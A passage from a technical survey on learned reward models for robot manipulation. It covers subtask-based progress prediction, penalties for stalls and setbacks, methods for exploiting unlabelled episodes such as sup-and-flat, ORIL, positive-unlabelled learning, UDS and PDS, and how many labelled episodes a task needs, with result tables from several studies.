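The rule halves the error in this example. It works even better near the end of a subtask, where neighbouring subtasks are easiest to confuse. When the screw is almost in, selecting the eighth subtask with p = 0 gives nearly the right answer. But the rule can't correct for a choice that is far off. If the model selected the first subtask, the estimate would be at most 1/9.

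Results on the toy car, which has up to ten subtasks, show how much wrong subtask choices can increase the error in predicted progress. Cao and colleagues ran the same pretrained progress predictor, not adapted to the car, with two sources of subtask choices. With its own choices, which were correct 69% of the time, the root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight, was 1.38 subtasks. With choices from GPT-6, which were correct 87% of the time, it fell to 0.49. If nearly all of the 1.38 came from wrong choices, those choices put progress off by about 2.5 subtasks, much more than confusing neighbouring subtasks would.

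After adaptation on 15 labelled episodes, Grana chose correctly 95% of the time, and the error was 0.39. No published comparison isolates the effect of training on wrong choices.

Splitting the estimate into subtasks was still more accurate than predicting whole-task progress directly. On the airplane, when both methods started from the same general-purpose model, splitting reduced the error by 17% with 15 labelled episodes and by 13% with 100, even with the wrong choices included.

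### Ordering marked events

*Event2Reward* applies the ordering idea to stalls and setbacks. In the table, p is the prediction at a moment during the event, a is the prediction at the reference moment before it, and b is the prediction after recovery.

| Event | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Stall | max(0, abs(p − a) − 0.02)² |
| Regression and recovery | max(0, p − min(a, b) + m)² |
| No further progress | max(0, p − a)² |
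| Unrecovered regression | max(0, p − a + 0.1)² |

The margin m is 0.1 or half of min(a, b), whichever is smaller. Suppose the model predicts 0.60 before the green block slips, 0.55 while the block lies in the basket and 0.65 after the gripper picks it up again. The margin is 0.1, so the penalty is (0.55 − 0.60 + 0.1)² = 0.0025. Training multiplies this penalty by ten and adds it to the cross-entropy on progress bins.

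These penalties change only p, because training holds a and b fixed when applying them. Apart from stalls, they can therefore only lower predictions, whereas Cabi and colleagues' ranking loss can also raise the higher prediction of a pair. If every prediction were 0, the first three penalties would also be 0, because m would shrink to 0.

Something similar happened in a test on simulated tasks, where a model trained on elapsed-time labels continued training on different labels. Its predictions counted as correctly ordered if they fell after an unrecovered loss.

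| Labels in continued training | Correct order | Average range of predictions in an episode |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time only | 42% | 0.593 |
| Marked events only | 59% | 0.002 |
| Both | 54% | 0.510 |

Training on marked events alone put the predictions in the right order most often, but they were so close together that a reward based on their changes would be almost zero. Adding elapsed-time labels spread the predictions out again and made their order slightly less accurate.

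Policies trained with the combined model had an average success rate of 36.7% over training on four tasks, compared with 19.6% for policies trained with elapsed time alone. With the same mix of episodes but no event penalties, the rate was 19.1%, so the gain came from the penalties rather than the extra episodes.

### Practical traps

**Few success frames.** If the green block settles at timestep 181, only 20 of the 200 timesteps show success, and a network that always predicts failure is right 90% of the time. Liang and colleagues weight each training batch so that both classes count equally. But when success frames get nine times the weight, a moment with a 10% chance of success gets a predicted probability of 50%. A project that uses these probabilities as rewards needs to correct them first. Extra weight also magnifies the effect of wrong success labels, and it can't add variety, because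 twenty frames of one finished stack still show only one arrangement of the blocks.

Because neighbouring images are almost identical, a long wait can dominate the average loss. If the arm holds the block still for ten seconds and then drops it in one second, plain squared error gives the wait ten times as much weight as the drop. Cabi and colleagues' ranking loss skips most pairs within such a wait because their sketched values are too close. *Event2Reward* samples at most eight comparison moments per event and averages within each event before averaging across events, so a long stall counts no more than a brief slip. With squared error, a project could get a similar effect by sampling equally from each stage and each marked setback.

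Validation data should show how the model performs on episodes it hasn't seen. If a project sets aside a random 10% of frames, about 99% of them will have at least one immediate neighbour in the training data, and the network can score well by memorising that neighbour's label. Cabi and colleagues set aside whole episodes instead. *Event2Reward* first groups records of the same attempt, then keeps all clips and marks from an episode on the same side of the split. The images it uses to show the model a completed task also come only from the training episodes.

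Each episode has to stay in the set it was assigned to, training or validation, through later rounds of labelling. If a validation episode joins the training data in the second round, a better score on it is no longer evidence that the model has improved at judging new episodes. Each round should also add some of the robot's new attempts to the validation set, because a model can score well on demonstrations and still misjudge the latest policy's failures.

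## Using the unlabelled episodes in training

The losses above use only labelled timesteps. For stacking, this excludes about 97% of the stored episodes from reward training, although the model has to score all of them afterwards. The unlabelled episodes take no annotation time and contain many of the failures that labelled demonstrations lack.

### Errors outside the labelled frames

A reward model trained only on labels from successful episodes can learn a wrong rule, such as rewarding any gripper that opens above the red block. The loss doesn't constrain the model's output on frames unlike the labelled ones, and policy training tends to steer the robot towards frames that the model overrates.

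Xu and Denil (2019) describe two such cases in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*. They fitted reward models to simulator rewards for 50 episodes of lifting a banana-shaped object and 200 episodes of stacking a red cube on a blue one, then trained a simulated arm with the predicted rewards. In the lifting task, the arm dropped the object while the gripper was outside the camera's view, and the predicted reward stayed high. In the stacking task, it got high predicted rewards by blocking the camera's view of every object. The labelled episodes came from policies at every stage of training, from random movement to expert skill, so they included plenty of poor behaviour, but evidently not enough of this kind.

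### Zeros for everything unlabelled

Konyushkova and colleagues tested a simple remedy in an early controlled study: give every frame of every unlabelled episode a reward of 0. Let D_E be the labelled demonstrations, D_U the unlabelled episodes, y the label of a frame (1 for success, 0 otherwise) and R the predicted probability of success. Training on labelled frames alone, which they call sup-demo, uses ordinary cross-entropy:

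L = E over D_E [ −y log R − (1 − y) log(1 − R) ]

Their semi-supervised version, sup-and-flat, adds a second average:

L = E over D_E [ −y log R − (1 − y) log(1 − R) ] + E over D_U [ −log(1 − R) ]

The two averages have equal weight, however many episodes each set contains. Twenty labelled demonstrations therefore count as much as 4,000 unlabelled episodes.

Zero is the right label for frames in which the gripper pushes the blue block around the basket, but not for the last frames of an unlabelled episode that ends with the green block on the red one. Such false zeros were common in the study. Randomly drawing one in 16 of the successful episodes produced between 181 and 371 demonstrations per task, which implies that roughly 36% to 74% of the 8,000 or so stored episodes had succeeded, depending on the task.

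### Why false zeros need not ruin the model

Consider one kind of success frame, such as the green block resting on the red one with the gripper open. Let p_E be its density in the labelled data, meaning the share of labelled frames that look like this, and p_U its density in the unlabelled data. If the network gives all these frames the same prediction R, they contribute

−p_E log R − p_U log(1 − R)

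to the loss. The derivative is zero when p_E / R = p_U / (1 − R), which gives

R = p_E / (p_E + p_U)

A success frame that is four times as dense in the labelled data as in the unlabelled data gets a predicted reward of 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. For a frame that doesn't show success, both loss terms are smallest when the prediction is 0. False zeros therefore lower the reward for success but leave it above the reward for failure.

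Suppose the labelled demonstrations are a random sample of all successes, and a share q of the unlabelled episodes succeed. Failed episodes contain no success frames, so p_U = q · p_E and the ratio simplifies to R = 1/(1 + q). R is 0.8 if one unlabelled episode in four succeeds, and falls only to 0.5 if they all do. At the success rates in the study, the best prediction for a success frame lies between about 0.57 and 0.74. All success frames get the same value, and multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best.

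Equal weighting of the two averages matters because pooling all frames could make R very small. With 20 labelled demonstrations and 4,000 unlabelled episodes at q = 0.25, pooling would give R = 20/(20 + 1,000), or about 0.02. Small errors on failure frames could easily exceed that.

### Where the argument fails

The derivation assumes that the network treats similar frames alike. A large network can instead memorise individual recordings and output 1 for the labelled stacks and 0 for the unlabelled ones, which gives a lower loss than predicting 0.8 for both. Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, guard against this by randomly distorting the training images and fitting the reward model to only half of the unlabelled episodes. Konyushkova and colleagues also keep half of the stored episodes out of reward training. The policy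 trains on all the stored episodes, so many of its rewards come from frames that the reward model could not have memorised.

Demonstrations may also differ from the robot's own successes. Suppose operators usually centre the green block, while the robot often leaves it near the edge of the red one. If centred stacks are four times as common in the labelled data as in the unlabelled data, and off-centre stacks are a quarter as common, their predicted rewards are 0.8 and 0.2. The policy gets little reward for an off-centre stack, even an adequate one. If no labelled demonstration shows an off-centre stack, its predicted reward falls to 0.

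Konyushkova and colleagues note that their methods can be adapted to numerical rewards, but assigning zeros to unlabelled frames is much riskier with reward curves than with plain success marks. With a sketched value y between 0 and 1, the best prediction becomes y · p_E / (p_E + p_U), so the density ratio can reverse the order of two frames. For example, a frame of a block held above the red one might have a sketched value of 0.65 and be four times as dense in the labelled data as in the unlabelled data, which gives a prediction of 0.52. A frame of a finished stack with a value of 0.95 and equal density in both sets gets 0.475.

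### Labels for whole episodes

Three of the methods in the study need only a set of successful episodes, without any marks inside them. The first is Offline Reinforced Imitation Learning (ORIL), which Żołna and colleagues developed. It uses flat labels, giving 1 to every frame of a successful demonstration and 0 to every unlabelled frame.

L = E over D_E [ −log R ] + E over D_U [ −log(1 − R) ]

Some of the labels of 1 are now also false, because the approach to the green block counts as success. The ratio p_E / (p_E + p_U) applies to every frame, not only to success frames. The opening pose is equally common in both sets, so its ratio is 0.5.

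Time-guided reward, or TGR, assumes that the first part of a demonstration shows unfinished work. It labels demonstration frames 0 up to a time t₀ and 1 afterwards:

L = E over D_E, t ≤ t₀ [ −log(1 − R) ] + E over D_E, t > t₀ [ −log R ] + E over D_U [ −log(1 − R) ]

The table shows the best possible predictions if 40% of the unlabelled episodes succeed and the demonstrations are a random sample of successes.

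| Labels | Opening pose | Finished task | Frame found only in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success frames alone (sup-demo) | 0 | 1 | Undetermined |
| Success frames and zeros (sup-and-flat) | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Flat labels (ORIL without corrections) | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0 |
| TGR, with t₀ correct in every episode | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |

All demonstrations of a task share one value of t₀, so it can't be correct in every episode. If t₀ is timestep 200, a demonstration that solves the task at timestep 300 has 100 timesteps wrongly labelled 1 before the first correct one. A demonstration that ends at timestep 120 has no timesteps labelled 1.

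The third method, TGR-i, replaces these rough labels with predictions from a model that trained on other episodes.

1. Split the demonstrations and the unlabelled episodes at random into halves A and B.
2. Fit one TGR model to A and another to B.
3. Use the model from A to label every frame in B, and the model from B to label every frame in A.
4. Fit new models to these labels, then repeat steps 3 and 4.

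In round i, the loss on half A is

L = E over A [ −R_B log R_A − (1 − R_B) log(1 − R_A) ]

where R_B is the fixed prediction from half B's previous model and R_A is the new model's prediction. The swap matters because a model that has memorised a false zero would return the same zero as the next target. The other half's model never trained on that frame, so it can recognise a hidden success by its resemblance to known ones. But swapping can't remove a mistake that both halves learn. If both models reward an open gripper above the red block, each passes the mistake to the other.

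### Four simulated tasks

Konyushkova and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated arm with two cameras. The labels came from the simulator's true reward, so they contained no human disagreement. Each episode ended 20 timesteps after the robot solved the task, or after 400 timesteps. A successful episode therefore had only about 20 success frames, and the last column follows from that count.

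| Task | Episodes with a success label only | Episodes with a label at every timestep | Labelled success frames, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put into box | 181 | 28 | 560 |
| Insertion | 199 | 16 | 320 |
| Slide | 206 | 19 | 380 |
| Stack banana | 371 | 47 | 940 |

With the smaller, fully labelled sets, sup-and-flat performed nearly as well as a policy trained on true rewards. Sup-demo used the same labels but matched sup-and-flat on only one task, and on some tasks it did worse than behavioural cloning.

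With the larger sets of success labels, ORIL clearly improved on cloning, and TGR-i was among the best methods on every task. Further rounds of refinement hardly changed the best TGR-i policies, but they made the results less sensitive to the method's settings. Using the flat labels directly as rewards, without fitting a model, worked well on the box task but did worse than cloning on insertion and slide. Most of the benefit on those two tasks therefore came from the model recognising unlabelled successes.

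The team also repeated the timestep-label experiments with two, four and eight times as many labelled episodes. Sup-demo improved substantially but seldom matched sup-and-flat, which performed about as well with the original labels as with eight times as many. A likely reason is that the added episodes were all successes, so they showed more finished tasks and more approaches but no failures, while the unlabelled half of the store had many failed episodes.

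These small label counts exclude another 59 to 101 episodes per task, which the team labelled from the unlabelled data to choose model settings such as t₀ and the learning rate. Insertion used 16 labelled episodes for training and 101 for validation. Counting both sets, sup-and-flat used between 95 and 117 labelled episodes per task. The results also depended on a policy algorithm that tolerates reward errors well.

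### Correcting for hidden successes

Positive-unlabelled learning treats the unlabelled data as a mixture of successes and failures instead of calling it all failure. Let η be the share of successes among the unlabelled frames, and let ℓ₀ = −log(1 − R) be the penalty for a frame whose target is 0. The average penalty over the unlabelled frames is

E_U[ℓ₀] = η · E_success[ℓ₀] + (1 − η) · E_failure[ℓ₀]

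The labelled successes provide an estimate of E_success[ℓ₀]. Subtracting it leaves the penalty on failures, although nobody has labelled a failure:

(1 − η) · E_failure[ℓ₀] = E_U[ℓ₀] − η · E_success[ℓ₀]

Suppose η is 0.25, and the average penalty is 0.60 on unlabelled frames and 2.0 on labelled successes. Hidden successes then account for 0.25 × 2.0 = 0.50 of the penalty on unlabelled frames, and failures account for the remaining 0.10. Training adds the term η · E_success[−log R], which raises the predictions for labelled successes.

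A network that memorises the data can make this estimate negative, which a real penalty can't be. If it gives every unlabelled frame a prediction near 0 and every labelled success a prediction near 1, the penalties might be 0.05 and 3.0, and the estimate becomes 0.05 − 0.25 × 3.0 = −0.70. Xu and Denil therefore use a version that stops rewarding the network for lowering the estimate once it falls more than a small tolerance below zero.

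If η is correct and the labelled successes are representative, the best prediction for a success frame is 1 instead of 1/(1 + q). If η is too low, the best prediction is η divided by the true share. For example, assuming 10% when the true share is 25% gives 0.4. But with representative labels, false zeros would only have rescaled the rewards, so the practical gain probably comes from training the model less strongly to tell labelled successes from unlabelled ones.

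The results for ORIL fit that explanation. The table gives the average return on two tasks. A policy receives a reward of 1 for each timestep at which the task is solved, up to a total of 400.

| Training method | Slide | Stack banana |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning demonstrations | 181 | 129 |
| Cloning all episodes | 103 | 210 |
| Flat labels used directly as rewards | 58 | 208 |
| Reward model with image distortion and split data | 173 | 232 |
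| Same, with positive-unlabelled correction | 214 | 257 |
| Same, with matched openings instead | 224 | 178 |
| True rewards | 312 | 300 |

The opening frames of episodes offer another way to guard against memorisation. The robot hasn't yet done anything useful in the first ten frames, so a model that scores them higher in demonstrations than in other episodes must be relying on irrelevant details. When this happens, Żołna and colleagues reverse the loss on those frames. Reversing the loss helped more than the positive-unlabelled correction on the slide task but worsened results on stacking.

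They also found that ORIL makes good use of large, untidy datasets. On the insertion task, with the number of demonstrations fixed at 189, performance rose to expert level as they added unlabelled episodes. When they doubled four other datasets by adding only poor episodes, ORIL's score on a simulated walking task barely changed, from 829 to 836, while cloning on all the data lost 37%. However, ORIL lost 27% on a running task.

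Xu and Denil instead use the correction to judge whether a frame resembles the labelled data closely enough for its predicted reward to be reliable. They train a second network to do this, with labelled frames as positives and the robot's own experience as unlabelled data. They set the reward to 0 wherever this network's output is 0.5 or less. In the stacking example, this removes the reward for hiding the objects from the camera. When they treated the robot's experience as negatives, without the correction, the second network memorised the labelled frames and suppressed too many correct rewards. With the correction, policies on the lifting task performed about as well as policies trained with true rewards.

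Both projects set η to 0.5. In their related imitation experiments, Xu and Denil found that a low η led the model to classify everything as a failure, and a high one led it to classify everything as a success. For a stored dataset, people could estimate η, the share of successes, by judging 100 random episodes. If 25 succeed, the standard error is about four percentage points. The share rises as a better policy adds rollouts to the dataset, so each round needs a new estimate.

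### Zero rewards without a reward model

*How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) presents UDS (unlabelled data sharing), a method that uses no reward model. Labelled timesteps keep their true rewards, and every unlabelled timestep gets 0, or the lowest reward the task allows. Offline reinforcement learning then trains on both. Sup-and-flat uses the zeros only to train the reward model, which can still give a high reward to an unlabelled success.

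The guarantee behind UDS compares the learned policy with the average behaviour in the combined data. Adding unlabelled episodes reduces the sampling error that comes from estimating the effects of actions from a small dataset, but the false zeros add a reward bias. In the bound, the sampling error grows with H² and the bias only with H, where H = 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of timesteps that matter to the return. Unlabelled episodes should therefore help most on long tasks with few labels and many unlabelled episodes.

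The bias from setting missing rewards to zero does no harm if labelled and unlabelled data cover the same situations in the same proportions. For example, if 3% of the visits to every situation have labels, each average reward shrinks to 3% of its true value and the best policy stays the same. If true rewards are never negative, zeros also have the advantage that they can't overestimate a reward, as a learned model's predictions can.

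Yu and colleagues tested UDS on a simulated one-legged hopping robot with 10,000 labelled timesteps and about a million unlabelled ones. An expert scores about 100 on the scale used here.

| Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Labelled data only | Zeros for unlabelled data | True rewards for all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 86.1 |
| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 64.6 |
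| Expert | Expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 112.3 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 38.9 |
| Medium | Expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 107.5 |
| Random | Medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 69.8 |
| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 102.8 |

Adding unlabelled data lowered the score in two rows, for different reasons. With expert labels and medium unlabelled data, giving the unlabelled data its true rewards worked no better than giving it zeros, so the added data or the policy algorithm caused the drop. With medium labels and random unlabelled data, true rewards improved the policy, while zeros made it much worse. Expert recordings gave large gains because offline reinforcement learning keeps the policy close to recorded actions, so good recordings help even when their rewards are wrong.

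On ten simulated tasks of lifting and placing objects from camera images, UDS reached an average success rate of 67.3%, compared with 60.8% for labelled data alone and 66.4% for true rewards on all data. In one diagnostic, about 60% of the unlabelled data had solved the task, so the zero rewards assigned to it weren't mostly correct by luck. Keeping only unlabelled timesteps with a high estimated future return, which reduces the mismatch between the data and the policy, raised the average to 75.0%.

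### Subtracting the uncertainty

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keep the reward model but lower its predictions where it is uncertain. Their method, PDS (provable data sharing), fits ten networks to the same labels. In its basic form, the reward is

r = max(μ − kσ, 0)

where μ is the mean of the ten predictions, σ their standard deviation and k the degree of caution. With k = 2, a familiar stack with μ = 0.80 and σ = 0.05 gets 0.70. A strange view with μ = 0.60 and σ = 0.35 gets 0. Setting k to 0 gives ordinary reward prediction, and a very large k gives zeros almost everywhere, as in UDS.

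In their experiments, the team started from the lowest of the ten predictions instead of the mean. They automatically set k to 25 times the relative drop in average predicted reward from labelled to unlabelled data. For example, if the labelled average is 0.5 and the unlabelled average is 0.4, k is 5. If the unlabelled average is equal to or higher than the labelled average, k is 0.

The theory behind PDS makes the same linear assumptions as SURE, which Zhang and colleagues built on PDS. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the guarantee says that the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most

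A / √(N_L C_L + N_U C_U) + B / √(N_L C_L)

N_L and N_U are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled timesteps. C_L and C_U measure how well each set covers the situations that the best policy would visit. As in SURE's bound, the first term comes from limited data and the second from uncertain rewards. If coverage is equal and there are 99 unlabelled timesteps for each labelled one, the unlabelled data cut the first term to a tenth and leave the second unchanged. Halving the second term requires four times as many labels with the same coverage.

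Hu and colleagues compared the three approaches on simulated robots with 50,000 labelled and 100,000 unlabelled timesteps. These are the rows where the labelled and unlabelled sets differ most in quality.

| Robot | Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Zeros | Plain predictions | PDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Expert | Random | 53.3 | 27.9 | 42.7 |
| Hopper | Random | Expert | 4.3 | 84.7 | 92.3 |
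| Walker | Expert | Random | 25.7 | 2.7 | 39.5 |
| Walker | Random | Expert | 0.4 | 95.3 | 101.4 |

Plain predictions did worst when the unlabelled data were random, probably because unfamiliar movements got false rewards. Zeros did worst when the unlabelled data were expert. PDS was best or second best in every row. However, these scores reflect more than reward accuracy, because the hopper in the second row scored only 40.1 with true rewards for all data, far below PDS.

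Yu and colleagues and Hu and colleagues got sharply different results when they gave unlabelled data a reward of 0. With random labelled data and expert unlabelled data, the hopper scored 95.9 in Yu and colleagues' study and 4.3 in Hu and colleagues'. The studies used different policy algorithms and different ratios of unlabelled to labelled data. Yu and colleagues had about 100 unlabelled timesteps for each labelled one, so almost every reward was 0 and the policy may have mostly copied the expert recordings. Hu and colleagues had only two unlabelled timesteps for each labelled one, so the labelled random movements made up a third of the data. Only these movements had positive rewards, which could have drawn the policy towards them.

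The two studies also disagree on four simulated tasks of opening and closing doors and drawers. Yu and colleagues report average success rates of 56.4% with zeros and 41.0% with plain predictions, while Hu and colleagues report average returns of 57.2 with zeros and 105.5 with plain predictions. A project therefore can't assume either option is a safe default, and it will learn more from a small trial with its own policy algorithm than from the published rankings.

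The caution in PDS also depends on its ten networks disagreeing when they are wrong. Networks fitted to the same labels can make the same mistake, such as all rewarding an open gripper above the red block. Xu and Denil tried a similar safeguard, using the lowest prediction of several networks. It helped at first on their walking task, but the policy later got worse. Their simulated robot kept practising and could find new errors in the predictions, which is a harder test of the networks than a fixed dataset.

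### Pseudo-labels and how errors spread

A newer approach uses a model to label the unlabelled episodes. In *ARM*, a model fitted to people's three-way labels (progress, no change or lost ground) predicts the same kinds of labels for unlabelled episodes. These predictions, called pseudo-labels, become training data for further models. Unlike flat zeros, they can mark progress as well as failure.

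The paper reports that the model labels more than 400,000 samples in eight hours on one graphics processor, while a human annotator labels 250. It calls this a speed-up of more than 133 times over human labelling, but 133 is the ratio to the 3,000 samples labelled by a vision-language model. The ratio to the human figure would be 1,600, and even that compares different units. The 400,000 figure matches the model's speed of 14.1 predictions a second, each covering about one second of video, while a human sample was probably a whole episode. On that reading, the model could label all 20 hours of towel folding in about 85 minutes and one person would need about 31 hours, so the real speed-up would be closer to 22 times.

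The benefit for the robot is less clear. Towel-folding success rose from 78.5% with SARM's stage-based rewards to 92.3% with *ARM*'s rewards, and to 99.4% with a different way of weighting the training data. These results support the three-way labels and the model built on them, but they don't show how much the pseudo-labels contributed, because none of the comparisons was between reward models trained with and without them.

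Pseudo-labels can also multiply a first model's mistakes. Suppose people label 50 of the 972 towel episodes, one label per second. That gives about 3,700 human labels, and the first model adds about 68,000 for the other episodes. If 5% of the added labels are wrong, the next model trains on about 3,400 wrong labels, almost one for every human label.

Scattered errors in the pseudo-labels do limited damage because correct labels on similar moments outnumber them. Consistent errors are worse. If the first model always labels a careful change of grip as a loss of progress, nearly all the pseudo-labels for that movement are wrong. The next model learns the same error from more examples, and its greater confidence makes the error harder to detect. Swapping halves of the data, as TGR-i does, would catch a memorised mistake but not this one.

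Adding up the labels to compute progress also spreads errors within an episode. In the towel episode described earlier, each label was worth 1/65 of the task, so ten idle seconds mistaken for progress would shift the total by 15%. But the policy uses the change in progress over short stretches, so the false reward is limited to those ten seconds. A false signal that the task is complete does more harm. If it raises progress from 0.60 to 1 at once, the false reward equals that of 26 correct steps forward.

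A project can limit these errors by keeping the human labels wherever they exist and giving them more weight than the pseudo-labels. People should also check a random sample of pseudo-labelled episodes before the next model trains on them.

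## How many labelled episodes a task needs

Published studies have used from five to more than a thousand labelled episodes per task, but these counts are hard to compare because episodes differ in length. DeepMind's 1,201 labelled stacking episodes contain at most 6.7 hours of video, the same as 100 four-minute assembly episodes. The clearest evidence on how accuracy improves with more labels comes from two four-minute assembly tasks. With a reward model already trained on other tasks, the first 15 labelled episodes produced most of the improvement, and the next 85 added little.

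### Fifteen episodes against a hundred

Cao and colleagues adapted four reward models to two tasks, assembling a model airplane (nine subtasks) and a toy car (up to ten). Episodes last three to five minutes. They trained each model once on 15 labelled episodes and once on 100, then used it to predict progress on at least 24 unseen episodes. The table gives root-mean-square errors, measured in subtasks. It also includes a version of Grana that was not trained on other tasks.

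| Reward model | Airplane, 15 | Airplane, 100 | Fall | Car, 15 | Car, 100 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARM | 0.747 | 0.485 | 0.262 | 1.124 | 0.539 | 0.585 |
| SARM2 | 0.498 | 0.461 | 0.037 | 0.629 | 0.472 | 0.157 |
| ROBOMETER | 0.493 | 0.487 | 0.006 | 0.658 | 0.549 | 0.109 |
| Grana without pretraining | 0.382 | 0.311 | 0.071 | 0.502 | 0.445 | 0.057 |
| Grana | 0.308 | 0.262 | 0.046 | 0.394 | 0.319 | 0.075 |

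In the same team's timing study, labelling took 1.5 minutes of work per minute of video. At that rate, 15 four-minute episodes take 1.5 hours to label and 100 take 10 hours. The "Fall" columns therefore show the effect of 8.5 extra hours of labelling.

Increasing the number of labelled episodes from 15 to 100 helped SARM most. Its error fell by 35% on the airplane and 52% on the car, where the reduction was 0.069 of a subtask per extra hour of labelling. Grana's error fell by 15% on the airplane and 19% on the car, where the reduction was 0.009 of a subtask per extra hour. But Grana with 15 episodes was already more accurate than SARM, SARM2 or ROBOMETER with 100, so switching to Grana reduced error more than the extra 8.5 hours of labelling did.

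If every prediction were either exactly right or off by exactly one subtask, an error of 0.308 would mean that 9.5% of predictions were off, and an error of 0.262 would mean that 6.9% were.

The first hours of labelling reduce error far more than later ones. With no labels from the car task, Grana's error on that task was 1.380. The first 1.5 hours of labelling, which covered 15 episodes, reduced the error by 0.986, and the next 8.5 hours reduced it by another 0.075. The reduction per hour was roughly 75 times as large in the first 1.5 hours.

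ROBOMETER's nearly flat result on the airplane is harder to explain. In their tests of SARM2, Chen and colleagues also found that ROBOMETER remained less accurate than much smaller networks after fine-tuning on the same ten tasks. They suggest this is because fine-tuning changed only adapters, which are small add-on parts of the network, and because the original vision-language training favours recognising what is in a scene over detecting small movements. Neither reason fits the airplane results well. Grana also trains adapters on a frozen vision-language model, and when a simpler version of it predicted whole-task progress directly, its error still fell from 0.462 to 0.359. ROBOMETER's earlier training on elapsed time may be hard to undo, or the result may be partly due to chance, since Cao and colleagues report one error per setting without a range.

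All these errors are distances from curves that Grana's own protocol produced. The four models trained on the same annotations and progress labels, so the others were not penalised for learning a different scale. But Grana probably has some advantage, because it adds up progress with the same formula that generated the test curves. A perfect score would mean perfect agreement with the protocol, including its assumption that every subtask counts equally.

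The errors also don't measure how much better a robot would perform. Lee and colleagues found in simulation that policies improved as the reward model's error on unseen episodes fell. However, Cao and colleagues used only the 100-episode reward models in their policy experiments on the airplane and car. Nobody has measured how many successes the 8.5 hours would add.

### What labels from other tasks contribute

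Grana without pretraining starts from a general vision-language model that has not been trained on Grana's progress labels. With 100 airplane episodes, it reached an error of 0.311, almost the same as the pretrained version reached with 15. Pretraining therefore saved about 85 episodes, or 8.5 hours. It saved more on the car, where the version without pretraining still had an error of 0.445 with 100 episodes, compared with 0.394 for the pretrained version with 15.

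With more labels for the new task, this advantage shrank slightly on the airplane, from 19% lower error to 16%, but grew on the car, from 22% to 28%.

Pretraining helps less when the new task doesn't fit the pretrained model's categories. SARM2 recognises a fixed list of actions, so someone has to match the new subtasks to that list by hand. With this matching, pretraining lowered its error by 10% and 18% with 15 episodes, but raised it by 4% and 2% with 100. SARM needs a new stage classifier for every task, and the effect of pretraining the rest of the model ranged from a 29% decrease in error to a 24% increase. Grana takes its subtasks as text and needs neither hand matching nor a new classifier.

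Cao and colleagues also varied the number of pretraining tasks while holding computation fixed. They tested the models on 50 new tasks without using any of those tasks' labels. Going from 15 pretraining tasks to 200 lowered the error by 35.3%, to 0.180. ROBOMETER, the best of the other models, had an error of 0.227. These errors are on a scale from 0 to 1 for the whole task, so they can't be compared directly with errors in subtasks.

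The percentage implies an error of about 0.278 after pretraining on 15 tasks. If true progress were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a model that always predicted 0.5 would have an error of 0.289. So very little of what the model learned from those 15 tasks may have carried over to new ones.

An error of 0.180 was low enough to be useful for training. Policies trained on Grana's rewards succeeded in 13 of 20 trials at inserting a star-shaped piece and in 8 of 12 at moving tubes from a box to a rack, again without reward labels from either task. Policies trained on the best competing reward source succeeded in 10 and 5 trials, only three fewer on each task.

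A team could also pay for GPT-6's subtask choices, which brought Grana's error on the car to 0.494 without any car labels. At one image per second, those choices cost about 20 US dollars per episode for episodes averaging 340 seconds, or about 20,000 dollars for 1,000 stored episodes. Labelling 15 episodes of that length would take about two hours and, judging by the car results, would give a lower error.

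Later users can skip the pretraining if the trained model is available, but somebody had to supply the data. Cao and colleagues don't report how many episodes their 200 tasks contain. If each task had 50 one-minute episodes with full annotations, marking them at the same rate would have taken 250 hours. SARM2's action recogniser used 200 hours of video from 100 tasks. At *RoboAtom*'s price of about 100 dollars per hour of video, marking the actions in those 200 hours would cost about 20,000 dollars.

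Elapsed-time labels greatly reduce the human labelling needed for pretraining, but the model then has to learn about setbacks from later labels. Liang and colleagues needed almost no new human annotation for ROBOMETER, and *Event2Reward* pretrained on about 20,000 hours of robot demonstrations and human videos.

Labels for one robot also help with another. Cao and colleagues took reward models already adapted to the airplane task and adapted them to a different robot with ten labelled episodes from that robot, which took about an hour to annotate. Grana's error on the new robot was 0.452, and ROBOMETER's was 0.556.

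### Whole-episode verdicts and unlabelled recordings

Labelling an episode as a success or failure takes much less time than annotating a progress curve, so people can label many more episodes in the same hours. In *Hindsight Unlocks Robot Test-Time Compute*, Hong, Pesaranghader and Yun (2026) varied both the number of these success-or-failure labels and the number of unlabelled recordings.

In this task, which differs from the assembly tasks, a simulated robot has to grasp a moving bottle. A planner proposes up to 32 ways to grasp it, and a selector must choose one before the robot moves. The method doesn't produce per-timestep rewards or train a policy, so its label counts apply to judging outcomes, not to tracking progress.

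The method has three steps.

1. Fit a small model, the reader, to predict success from a 1.2-second clip of the gripper closing, using recordings with verdicts.
2. Use the reader to score the recordings without verdicts.
3. Train the selector to predict those scores from the scene and the planned movement alone.

The next table gives the percentage of successful grasps on 512 test scenes. Each extra recording shows one randomly chosen grasp in a new scene. Hong and colleagues tried two kinds of selector, a neural network and a set of decision trees.

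| Labelled scenes | Network, labels only | Network, 142 recordings | Network, 1,080 recordings | Trees, labels only | Trees, 1,080 recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 59.2 | 63.4 | 68.2 | 69.9 | 74.8 |
| 32 | 60.1 | 64.6 | 71.9 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| 64 | 65.0 | 69.8 | 76.2 | 77.6 | 79.0 |
| 128 | 68.4 | 73.2 | 78.3 | 79.8 | 80.7 |

For the network, unlabelled recordings made up for a shortage of labels, as unlabelled episodes did for sup-and-flat: 16 labelled scenes and 1,080 recordings worked as well as 128 labelled scenes alone. For the trees, the recordings added about five points with 16 labelled scenes but only one with 128. The number of labels that recordings can replace therefore depends on the learner, even when the task and data stay the same. (A hand-written rule that compared the arrival times of gripper and bottle reached 71.0% without any labels, better than the network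 managed with labels alone.)

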